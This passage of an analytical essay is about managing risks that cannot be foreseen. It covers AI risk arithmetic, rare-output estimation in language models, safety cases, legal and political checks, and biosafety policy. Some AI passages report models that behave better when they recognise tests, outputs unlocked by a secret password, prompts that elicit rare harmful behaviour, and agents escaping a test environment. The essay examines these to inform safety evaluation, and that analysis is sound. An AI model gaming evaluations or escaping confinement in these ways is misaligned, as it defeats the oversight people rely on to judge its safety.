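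So long-run safety doesn't require zero risk, and Yampolskiy is wrong if he means that it does. But he also predicts that each generation of AI will be harder to control, which would make the yearly risk rise. If the risk started at 1% and doubled every year, the chance of avoiding failure would fall below half within six years. This forecast supports his case much more strongly than the comparison with perpetual motion does, but the arithmetic can't show whether the forecast is true.

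### What might make the risk fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe one way the risk of catastrophe could rise and then fall. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and their future becomes more valuable, so they are willing to give up more for safety. This assumes sensible policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also report the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that people have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger.

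Their model distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk builds up for as long as people remain at a given level of technology, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from developing something new. Stopping all technological progress would avoid new transition risks but leave state risk constant, which would eventually lead to failure. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually above zero. This conclusion concerns the overall speed of progress, so it isn't an argument against Yampolskiy's ban. They accept that holding back particular dangerous technologies may do more good than changing the overall speed.

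*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. It starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and assumes that half of the cumulative risk is state risk. If H is the cumulative risk, the chance of survival is e^(−H), so a 25% chance of survival corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.39.

On these figures, spending twice as long at every level of capability would double the state risk and raise the chance of catastrophe to 87.5%. If the extra time also produced safety research that halved every risk, the chance would fall to about 65%. Whether slowing down helps therefore depends on what researchers achieve with the time. The 75% is based on judgement, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

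### Irreversible harm and shared causes

When people can recover from failures, the number and severity of failures matter more than the chance of having none, and early failures can help prevent later ones. When the first failure is irreversible, engineers can't use it this way. They have to learn from near misses and from failures of weaker systems, which may not resemble the failure they most need to prevent.

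Koçak and colleagues find that this is one of the main differences between Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present systems can do, but they disagree about how quickly new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects a countermeasure to follow each new threat, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks persuasion attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. His expectation is reasonable for harms that arrive gradually, but much less so for one that leaves no time to respond.

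Correlated failures also change the result. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) describes someone who stores data on a disk that has a 50% chance of failing in any year. She adds one disk a year in a separate place and replaces any that fail. If the disks fail independently, her data has about a 29% chance of lasting forever, and nearly all the danger comes in the first few years. But if there is a constant yearly chance, however small, that one event destroys every disk, the chance of the data lasting forever is zero. For the data to have any chance of lasting forever, she would also have to keep reducing that shared risk.

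Three safety filters that each miss 1% of attacks together miss one in a million if their errors are independent. But if one attack in a thousand uses a trick that gets past all three, they miss at least one in a thousand. Filters built from similar language models may well share such a weakness.

When many copies of a system tend to fail together, the chance of any failure can be lower, but more copies fail at once. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously this year. If they fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. If they fail only together, because of a shared flaw, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail. The average number of failures is one in both cases. Independent failures are worse if a single failure is irreversible, while shared failures are worse if people can handle one failure at a time but not a thousand.

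Eubanks also considers a single intelligent system that can't rely on copies. To survive, it has to predict both dangers in its surroundings and the effects of changing its own rules. He points out that, because of the halting problem, no general method can determine whether such systems will eventually destroy themselves. He then reduces their chance of survival by Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. This is a mistake because nobody builds such a system by choosing a program at random.

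### What a clean test record shows

A limit of one in a billion is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. The simplest evidence is a record of tests without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

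For large n, this gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Suppose a company tests a chatbot in 30,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answers. The upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers, at 95% confidence, is about one in 10,000 conversations. If the public then has ten million conversations a day with the chatbot, the test can't rule out 1,000 dangerous answers a day, though the true number may be far lower.

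To establish a rate below one in a billion per hour by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. So they calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If a crash requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail together once in ten billion. Establishing each system's rate by testing takes only 300,000 hours without a failure. The calculation depends heavily on the systems being independent, since a shared cause that disables both once in a million hours would exceed the limit a thousandfold. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, therefore covers how to justify the assumptions and data as well as how to calculate the probability.

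The rule of three is least helpful for rare catastrophes. Ten years without a catastrophe would show only that the yearly risk was probably below 26%. If the catastrophe is extinction, the record doesn't support even that conclusion, because anyone alive to check it would find no extinction, however high the risk had been.

The rule also assumes the trials are like the situations the system will meet later. Alfonseca and colleagues mention the safe record of ordinary software, which is therefore weak evidence about a superintelligence. A creative system makes the problem worse because it can produce situations that were not in the test, and hostile users will look for such situations.

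A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers further trained language models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If they were no safer outside the tests, their benchmark results would overstate their safety.

### Estimating outputs too rare to see

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a test of practical size. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton studied how often very small language models would choose a particular word or fragment as the most likely next one, given random input from a specified source. They ran each model on billions of inputs to find the true frequencies, then tested whether methods that use less computation could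 estimate frequencies as low as one in a billion.

One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output. It then corrects for the search by giving less weight to inputs that the search made more common. For example, if a type of input appears 1,000 times as often in the search as in normal use, each one counts as a thousandth of an input. The other method fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and calculates how often they would reach the values that produce the output.

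Both methods did better than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only if its search finds inputs that produce the output. If the model produces the output only after a secret password, the search may never find it. The other method doesn't need an example of the output, but it relies on the fitted distribution being right in its extreme tail, where there is little or no data.

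Jones, Tong and colleagues studied larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They sampled queries and estimated the probability that the model would respond to each one with a certain harmful behaviour. The behaviour may be very unlikely to appear in any one response, but it is much more likely for some queries than for others. They measured how the highest probability grew as they added queries, and extrapolated the trend to much larger numbers of queries.

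Their method predicted behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This is much better than waiting for a failure, because a company could use it to judge whether a behaviour absent from a small trial was likely to appear after release. But the forecast is valid only if later queries come from the same source as the sample, and hostile users choose queries to produce the behaviour they want. Großmann cites a theoretical result that, within its framework, a sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model gives some probability. Someone who knows how to prompt the model may therefore often get an output that is extremely rare in ordinary use.

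All these methods also need a way to recognise the output. They can estimate how often a model will give instructions for a known poison, but not how often it will invent a danger that nobody has described.

### Forecasting levels and contents

Forecasters have a similar problem. They can sometimes predict how well a system will perform without predicting what it will produce. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the length of a task is the time it takes a person. If the agent completes half of all tasks of length T, the length at which it completes a share p is

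T × ln p / ln 0.5.

For an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks, this model predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 39 minutes and 99% on tasks under two minutes. The model is simple and may not fit every agent, but anyone can test it. It doesn't predict which step will go wrong or what the agent will do instead.

Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he had published work in 2012 on how AI would escape from any confinement, and that the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in 2026 had confirmed it. The forecast was right that escapes would happen, but this doesn't show that every form of confinement will fail. The forecast also had no deadline, which makes it hard to prove wrong, and it didn't identify the weakness the agents would use. Yampolskiy argues that people can't predict how a superintelligence would cause harm, just as squirrels couldn't predict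 how humans might kill them.

Forecasts of levels can also fail, as Deutsch's forecast about machine mathematics may have. Others are hard to score because people define the predicted event differently. Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that prediction markets expected AGI in 2026. He thought it had already arrived under one definition he mentioned, being better than an average person across common tasks, but nobody has yet shown that AGI exists by Deutsch's definition.

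A correct forecast of how capable a model will be can still be useful for safety. A company that expects its next model to be very good at finding software flaws can improve its security before training the model, even if it doesn't know which flaws the model will find.

### Safety cases

Engineers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It begins with a claim, such as "the chance that this system helps someone make a dangerous virus is below one in a million per year". The developer divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The evidence might include a proof that the system can't send anything except through a monitor, test results for the monitor, and an estimate of how often the system produces a dangerous design. An independent reviewer then looks for gaps in the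 argument.

A safety case can include a guarantee without relying on it entirely. It also requires the developer to state assumptions that a reviewer can challenge. For example, if two parts of the argument both assume that the system doesn't recognise tests, the reviewer can see that they may fail together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes risk assessment from established safety engineering as a promising method for advanced AI, because it can support an argument to outsiders as well as to the developer's own staff.

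Safety cases have serious weaknesses. The developer usually writes the case and wants it to succeed. A persuasive argument may omit a danger that nobody has thought of, which is especially likely with a creative system. The evidence may also be far too weak for the main claim, since a few million tests can't show that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Großmann argues for monitoring systems continuously rather than relying on a single certificate, and a safety case suits that approach if the developer has to revise it whenever the system or its use changes.

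In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. One reason to start this early is that a system may be dangerous before anyone decides whether to release it. Yampolskiy argues that a capable system may already be able to escape during testing. But a safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a finished product, because the system doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. The developer has to rely on forecasts of how capable it will become, tests of earlier models, and barriers strong enough to hold if the forecast is too low. In the safety case, the developer could also commit to stop training if the system reached a stated level of capability, which requires measuring that capability but not predicting the system's ideas.

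## How law and politics manage people whose ideas cannot be foreseen

A new prime minister takes office without a safety case. Voters cannot know what ideas she will have once she is there, and her record is weak evidence of how she will use powers she has never held. Philosophers from Plato onwards hoped to solve this problem by choosing the right ruler, but Popper thought "Who should rule?" was the wrong question.

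### Popper's change of question

Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, complained that readers had missed the main point of his 1945 book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Plato asked who should rule, and answered that the best people should. Marx asked whether workers or capitalists should rule. Popper asked instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. The United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism* quotes Popper's original question from the book, which was how to prevent "bad or incompetent rulers" from "doing too much damage".

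To choose the best ruler, people have to forecast what each candidate will do, even in situations nobody has imagined, whereas to remove a bad one they only have to recognise bad government after living under it. Popper quotes the Athenian leader Pericles, who said that only a few people may originate a policy but everyone can judge it. Popper claims only that dismissal by majority vote is the best method anyone has invented so far, not that the majority is usually right.

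The prospect of dismissal also affects rulers still in office. In *On the Theory of Democracy*, a 1987 article for Der Spiegel, Popper argues that a government has a strong incentive to keep voters content if they can throw it out, and loses that incentive once it knows they can't easily do so.

The Athenians sometimes banished a leader as a precaution, without a trial or a finding of guilt, a practice called ostracism. This relied on a forecast that nobody could check afterwards, because the exile never got the chance to become a tyrant.

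Popper's method has weaknesses. Voters need to know whom to blame, and he thought coalition governments made this hard, because a party can lose 5 or 10 per cent of its votes and stay in power with a new partner. He therefore preferred a system with two large parties. But he admitted that voters often keep a bad government because the opposition seems no better, and that unelected officials are hard to hold to account under any system.

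A more serious danger is that voters elect someone who then abolishes elections. Popper answers that no majority, however large, has the right to give up the power to dismiss its rulers. This principle is sound, but it protects people only if judges, officials and soldiers refuse to help a ruler who breaks it. His method also assumes that a bad ruler can't do unbearable harm before the next election. *In Favor of "Leader Proofing"* (2016) recommends limiting that harm by building political institutions that have little need for strong leaders, who may do as much damage as good.

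Courts, businesses and armies deal with people whose ideas they can't foresee. They use punishment after publication, liability for damage, contracts that give someone the right to decide, and rules that require two people to agree.

### Free expression with punishment afterwards

A prior restraint is a legal ban on expression imposed before publication. English governments once required printers to obtain a licence, so an official could read a book and stop its publication. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone described the freedom that replaced this system, under which anyone may publish without permission, but an author who publishes something illegal "must take the consequence of his own temerity". Legal action begins only after publication, when the injured person can sue or a prosecutor can bring charges. A court can then judge what the author wrote instead of guessing what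 someone will write.

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In autumn 1927, a Minneapolis paper, The Saturday Press, published nine issues that accused the police chief of taking bribes and associating with gangsters, among other charges against officials. A 1925 Minnesota law allowed judges to close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical. The publisher could defend himself only by showing that his charges were true and published with good motives and for justifiable ends. A judge closed the paper and banned its owners from ever publishing another of the same kind.

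The judge could not list the articles the owners might write in future, so he had to ban a category that the law hardly defined. An owner who wanted to criticise the police again would have had to satisfy the court about the new publication or risk up to a year in jail. Chief Justice Hughes called this the essence of censorship, and the Supreme Court struck down this part of the law.

Minnesota's supreme court had defended the law by arguing that punishment after publication doesn't work, because victims of scandal seldom go to court and libel prosecutions don't effectively suppress scandal. Without arguing that libel prosecutions worked better, Hughes replied that giving officials the power to prevent publication would cause a worse evil. He quoted James Madison, who thought it better to leave a few "noxious branches" on the tree than to prune away healthy ones too. The rule against prior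 restraint therefore rests on the judgement that society can bear the harm from such publications more easily than it can bear censorship, and not on an expectation that they will be rare.

Punishment after publication is inadequate when the publication does irreparable damage. Hughes accepted that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. If an enemy used the dates to sink a ship, jailing the editor would not undo the deaths.

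In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of American decisions about Vietnam. The court held that there is a heavy presumption against any prior restraint. Two justices would have allowed one only to prevent grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country.

### The hydrogen bomb article

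Eight years later the government persuaded a judge that an article met this standard. Howard Morland had written it for the magazine *The Progressive* to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editor argued that the information was already public, and that publishing it would show citizens how useless official secrecy was. In March 1979 the judge banned publication of the technical parts (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). He believed that no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

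Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid wasting time on mistaken approaches. He gave the example of French physicists in the 1930s, who left a simple point about chain reactions out of their equation, which nobody noticed for about a year. He did not think readers could build a bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and a team of imaginative scientists. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion.

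Warren's main reason for banning the article was what he called the "disparity of risk". People can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or reverse a judge's mistake, but they can't restore lost lives. If he wrongly banned the article, the magazine would lose some of its freedom for a time, but wrongly allowing it could eventually lead to nuclear war. Warren compared the worst outcomes without estimating how likely either was, so his reasoning could justify banning almost any article that someone could connect to nuclear war. He limited it by finding that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources, and that public debate about nuclear policy did not need them.

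The ban did not keep the information secret. The magazine's lawyers soon discovered that officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports on hydrogen bombs, which had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. In his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), issued in June, Warren kept the ban in place. He accepted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists had read the reports, but held that an official mistake did not make them legally public. He also found that recent newspaper and magazine articles were too vague to reveal the secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers later published the information, the government gave up, and The Progressive printed the article in November.

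The restraint delayed one article by about eight months. It may have helped to spread the secret, since the case led a Milwaukee newspaper to publish its own articles on the subject. One lawsuit cannot show how well prior restraint works in general, but this one illustrates an important weakness. Warren's order bound the magazine and its staff, while anyone with enough skill and patience could assemble the idea. Warren himself mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in Life magazine.

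Warren could at least read the article before he banned it, which no judge can do with an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Liability and the negligence test

If someone's carelessness injures another person, the victim can sue for compensation. The court acts only after an injury, but people who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them. Lawmakers therefore don't have to foresee every new activity and write safety rules for it.

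The American judge Learned Hand gave a simple test for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Let B be the cost, or burden, of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the loss. Someone who leaves out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

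Few precautions prevent every accident, so economists usually take P to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a workshop stores flammable solvent next to a row of houses, and a fire would cause £5 million of damage. Sprinklers would cost £20,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of a fire from 1% to 0.2%. This reduces the expected damage by 0.8% of £5 million, or £40,000 a year, so the owner is negligent if he doesn't install them. If they cost £60,000 a year, he would not be negligent for not installing them, and the neighbours would bear the loss from any fire.

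The test gives the owner the wrong incentive if he can't pay for the damage. Suppose that his company is worth only £1 million and has no insurance. It can't lose more than that, so to the company the sprinklers are worth only 0.008 × £1 million, or £8,000 a year. It will save money by leaving them out, even though everyone can see that they are worth buying. If A is the company's assets, its own calculation is

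B < P × (L or A, whichever is smaller).

Once the damage a company could cause exceeds its assets, the prospect of even greater damage gives it no further reason to be careful. Two companies worth £1 million each, facing the same probabilities of disaster, will spend the same on safety even if one could destroy a street and the other a city.

Governments often make insurance compulsory. An insurer that would have to pay £5 million after a fire has good reason to insist on sprinklers. But insurers have limited funds and need data on past accidents to set prices, and nobody would be left to sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

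Liability also gives weak protection against harm that nobody expected, because courts generally limit negligence to foreseeable kinds of damage. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, furnace oil had leaked from a ship into Sydney harbour, where welding sparks ignited it and the fire damaged a wharf. The court held that the ship's operators were not liable for the fire, because a reasonable person would not have known that this oil could burn on water. Under strict liability, people who carry out certain dangerous activities pay for the harm even if they took every reasonable precaution, so they have a reason to look for dangers that they would not have been found negligent for missing.

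Evidence on how well liability works is mixed. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) found that fewer than 2% of injuries caused by negligence in New York hospitals led to a malpractice claim, which supports the Minnesota court's remark that victims seldom sue. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that deaths rose when American states made drivers less liable by restricting lawsuits after car accidents, while an earlier RAND study by Loughran found no significant effect.

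Some companies also appear to exploit the limit on what they can pay. A large company can leave its dangerous work to a small one, which can go bankrupt if workers later fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. The exact figure is less convincing than the general pattern, because it depends on separating this motive from the many other reasons for starting a small company.

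### Contracts that leave decisions open

A drug company that pays a laboratory to look for new medicines can't write a contract that covers every molecule the laboratory might discover. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. The two sides can still agree on who will make decisions if something unexpected happens. For example, the company might choose which molecules to test on patients, while the laboratory decides when to publish its results.

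Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership of an asset as the right to make every decision about it that the contract leaves open. A contract can therefore deal with an event that neither party imagined, as long as they can tell whose decision it is. Popper's theory of democracy has a similar structure, in which voters keep the right to dismiss a government without listing every policy that would justify doing so.

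The right to decide can also pass from one party to another. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) explains loans partly this way. A business owner makes the decisions as long as she repays the bank, and the bank can take control if she doesn't. The bank needs only a trigger that a court can easily check, such as a missed payment, so it doesn't have to foresee which of her ideas might fail or understand why one did.

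Whoever has the right to decide may abuse it. Suppose a laboratory could spend £20 million on a project that would earn £30 million, but needs permission from a company that owns an essential patent. Once the laboratory has spent the money, the company can demand half of the £30 million, leaving the laboratory with a loss of £5 million. If the laboratory expects this, it won't start, and a project that would have made a profit of £10 million never happens. The laboratory would go ahead if it owned the patent, but the company might then have less reason to invest in its own work. Grossman and Hart conclude that ownership should go to the party whose investment matters more.

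In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that the theory of incomplete contracts overstates the difficulty of describing the future. If the parties can foresee how much money each possible outcome would bring them, they may be able to write a contract that works just as well as one that describes every event. This objection is strong for ordinary business deals, where people often know roughly how much they could gain or lose, but much weaker for a discovery that could prove worthless, make a fortune or kill thousands of people.

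A right to decide is also useless to someone who learns about the event too late or doesn't understand it. Investors can vote to stop a dangerous research project only if somebody tells them it is dangerous.

### Divided powers and two-person rules

Popper's question leads to limits on what any one person can do. According to *Plato contra Popper on 'Who should rule?'*, he once called the problem of "checks and balances" the fundamental problem of political theory. A parliament that must approve taxes or a court that can cancel an unlawful order can stop a ruler's plan before it does damage.

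Armed forces apply the same idea to acts that are too dangerous to leave to punishment afterwards. In an American nuclear missile crew, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule applies to every launch attempt, so nobody has to predict whether either officer will go mad, join an enemy or have a new idea about strategy. It works because a launch is an exactly defined event that requires equipment under the armed forces' control. The rule acts as a runtime monitor, except that it relies on a second person's judgement instead of a program.

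A second key also makes it more likely that a necessary act won't happen. Suppose each officer has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly attempting an act in a given year, and a 2% chance of being unable or unwilling to carry it out when it is necessary. The table compares three rules, assuming that the officers fail independently and that wrongful attempts coincide.

| Rule | Chance that a wrongful act goes ahead | Chance that a necessary act fails |
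|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| Both of two officers must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4% |
| Any two of three officers must agree | About 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Adding a third officer makes wrongful acts slightly more likely than under the two-key rule, but makes the system far more dependable when it has to act. Companies use similar arrangements for large payments, which may need signatures from any two of several directors.

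The danger is much greater than these figures indicate if the officers' mistakes have a common cause. A forged order may deceive both of them. A junior officer may turn his key because he trusts his senior, in which case the second key adds almost no protection. Someone also has to decide which acts need two people. American missile crews can't launch alone, but the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement.

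Divided power also makes correction harder by obscuring who is responsible. Popper disliked coalitions because voters can't tell which party to punish. The same problem affects any decision that several people must approve, since each may rely on the others to notice a problem and blame them afterwards. Requiring several approvals is still worthwhile for a nuclear launch, where blame afterwards would achieve little, but it makes less sense for ordinary policies that voters can reverse.

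### When nobody can correct the mistake

Critics object that most of these methods assume that people will survive the harm and that offenders fear punishment. A court can't compensate the dead, and voters can't dismiss a government that has destroyed the country. Punishment also has little effect on someone who expects to die in the attack or never to be caught. Patel put to Deutsch a related point from the economist Tyler Cowen, that destroying things costs much less than building them and that a bomb as powerful as a nuclear weapon might one day cost only $60,000.

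Deutsch answered that growing knowledge has made civilisation safer throughout its history. Plagues once killed a third or a half of the population, and until recently an asteroid ten kilometres wide would have wiped out humanity. He said that such an asteroid would now merely mean higher taxes. That is far too optimistic, because nobody has shown that people could deflect an asteroid of that size. The one whose orbit NASA changed in 2022, by crashing a spacecraft into it, was only about 160 metres wide.

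Deutsch also rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of discovery to drawing balls from a jar that contains at least one black ball, which represents an invention that destroys civilisation. Deutsch thinks every harmless discovery reduces the number of black balls left in the jar. Vaccines, for example, make some deadly diseases manageable. But a discovery can also add black balls, as nuclear physics did when it made the hydrogen bomb possible. Deutsch concedes that the next ball could be fatal and that no law of nature prevents this.

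He doubted that people have the technology to end civilisation, even if they wanted to. If they "unleashed hell all over the world", he said, the survivors would resolve never to do it again. This may be true of present weapons, but it answers the objection only if somebody is left to learn from the mistake.

The law can act before a disaster happens. Prosecutors can charge people with attempting or conspiring to commit a crime, or with possessing materials illegally. An official can refuse to license a nuclear plant without needing to deter anyone or know what the applicant is thinking. Warren pointed out that readers of the hydrogen bomb article would still lack the industry needed to build one. A government that fails to keep the physics secret can still control enriched uranium and the machines that produce it. Such controls work as long as the dangerous act requires something scarce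 or the cooperation of many people. They would fail against Cowen's $60,000 bomb if one person could make it from ordinary supplies.

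## How science manages research whose results may be dangerous

Governments pay virologists to find out things that nobody knows, and some of those things could help someone start an epidemic. A funder can't forbid a discovery that nobody has described, for the reason MacIntyre gave about the wheel. But it can control the materials and methods researchers use and what they publish.

These controls act at different times. A rule about who may keep a dangerous virus applies before an experiment begins, when people can only guess what it will produce. Publication rules apply once there is a result to judge, but by then the researchers already know the result and may have the virus in storage.

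### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment. Nobody had made such an organism before, so biologists did not know whether the danger was real.

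In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. They had no power to enforce the pause, but scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it.

The scientists agreed to match containment to estimated risk. Experiments that seemed almost harmless could go ahead with ordinary laboratory precautions, riskier ones needed sealed cabinets and restricted entry, and a few had to be postponed. The scientists also wanted to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This barrier was useful because it didn't require anyone to predict exactly what an inserted gene would do, though it could fail if the gene passed to a hardier microbe.

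The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. Researchers then tested the original fears and found that the standard laboratory bacterium survived poorly in the human gut, and that bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

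Asilomar shows that scientists can voluntarily stop promising work, start again under strict rules, and loosen the rules as evidence comes in. It doesn't show that the pause prevented a disaster, because the experiments would probably have been harmless. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to develop them, and a voluntary pause would not have stopped that programme.

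Half a century after Asilomar, the guidelines are still in force, with many amendments. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease, reflecting regulators' concern about what an organism can do as well as whether someone has altered its genes.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it. The true death rate was probably lower, since doctors tend to miss mild cases.

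The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December a panel that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. The next month 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted about a year.

Leaving out the details was a problem because health officials in countries with bird flu might need them, and nobody had a system for sending them only to those officials. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay. In March the American panel considered revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

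Nobody is known to have misused them. But this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because someone might still do so.

Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had helped fund the research, argued that its benefits outweighed its risks. He thought a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature, and that scientists had to take some risks to stay ahead of it. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson replies in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the controversy began. He adds that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, so the work had not helped anyone predict it.

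The second objection is weak, since an epidemic of one virus doesn't show that studying another is useless. The first is much stronger, because by the time the panel met, both teams had already made their viruses and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta. An earlier review could have considered whether to do the experiments at all.

### American policy on gain of function

Gain-of-function research alters a microbe or toxin in ways that may make it more harmful, more infectious or able to infect new hosts. Scientists do this to anticipate how microbes may evolve and to design vaccines. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding this research on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health lifted the ban in December 2017 and added an extra review for risky proposals, according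 to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

A 2024 policy merged several earlier ones and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a stricter replacement and told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. At the signing, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said such research doesn't protect people from pandemics and might cause one by accident. Within two days, NIH had stopped accepting new applications for it (*Implementation Update*, 2025). Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines for the replacement policy had passed without one being issued.

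It came on 20 July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts experiments that might make a biological agent more dangerous into two groups, which it treats differently:

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed dangerous outcome, and could seriously harm society | Banned |
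| Could potentially produce such an outcome and such harm | Allowed only after an independent body has reviewed it and the funder has confirmed that it is not in the banned group |

The word "achieves" means that an unexpected result can turn permitted research into banned research, so scientists must keep checking their work. If it may now be banned, they must stop immediately and tell their institution and funder within 24 hours. An institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

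Requiring scientists to stop when an unexpected danger appears is a sensible way to handle results that nobody can foresee. But like a monitor that detects a breach too late, it may stop the work only after the dangerous organism already exists. The penalty may also discourage harmless research close to the rule's limits, because an institution can lose its funding for failing to recognise an unexpected danger, even if nobody meant to break the rule.

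Scientists first judge for themselves whether their proposals are dangerous. To discourage false or careless declarations, the review body can audit up to a quarter of those that report no danger. The policy defines a potential outcome as one that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. That standard works best for experiments similar to earlier ones, because experts may have no good basis for estimating the likely outcomes of a very original experiment.

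The new policy also replaces lists of regulated microbes with a general definition of risk. The definition covers new microbes that a list would miss, but a list is easier to follow and leaves less room for disagreement. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

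The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) also objects to the ban. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training, because banning research that helps detect and treat disease is itself a risk. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, supports the ban but agrees that scientists must study dangerous natural viruses. He cites a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, when scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that the virus passed between people only with difficulty. His distinction between natural and enhanced microbes is useful, but experiments don't always fit it, since a study of how a natural microbe responds to a drug may produce a resistant strain.

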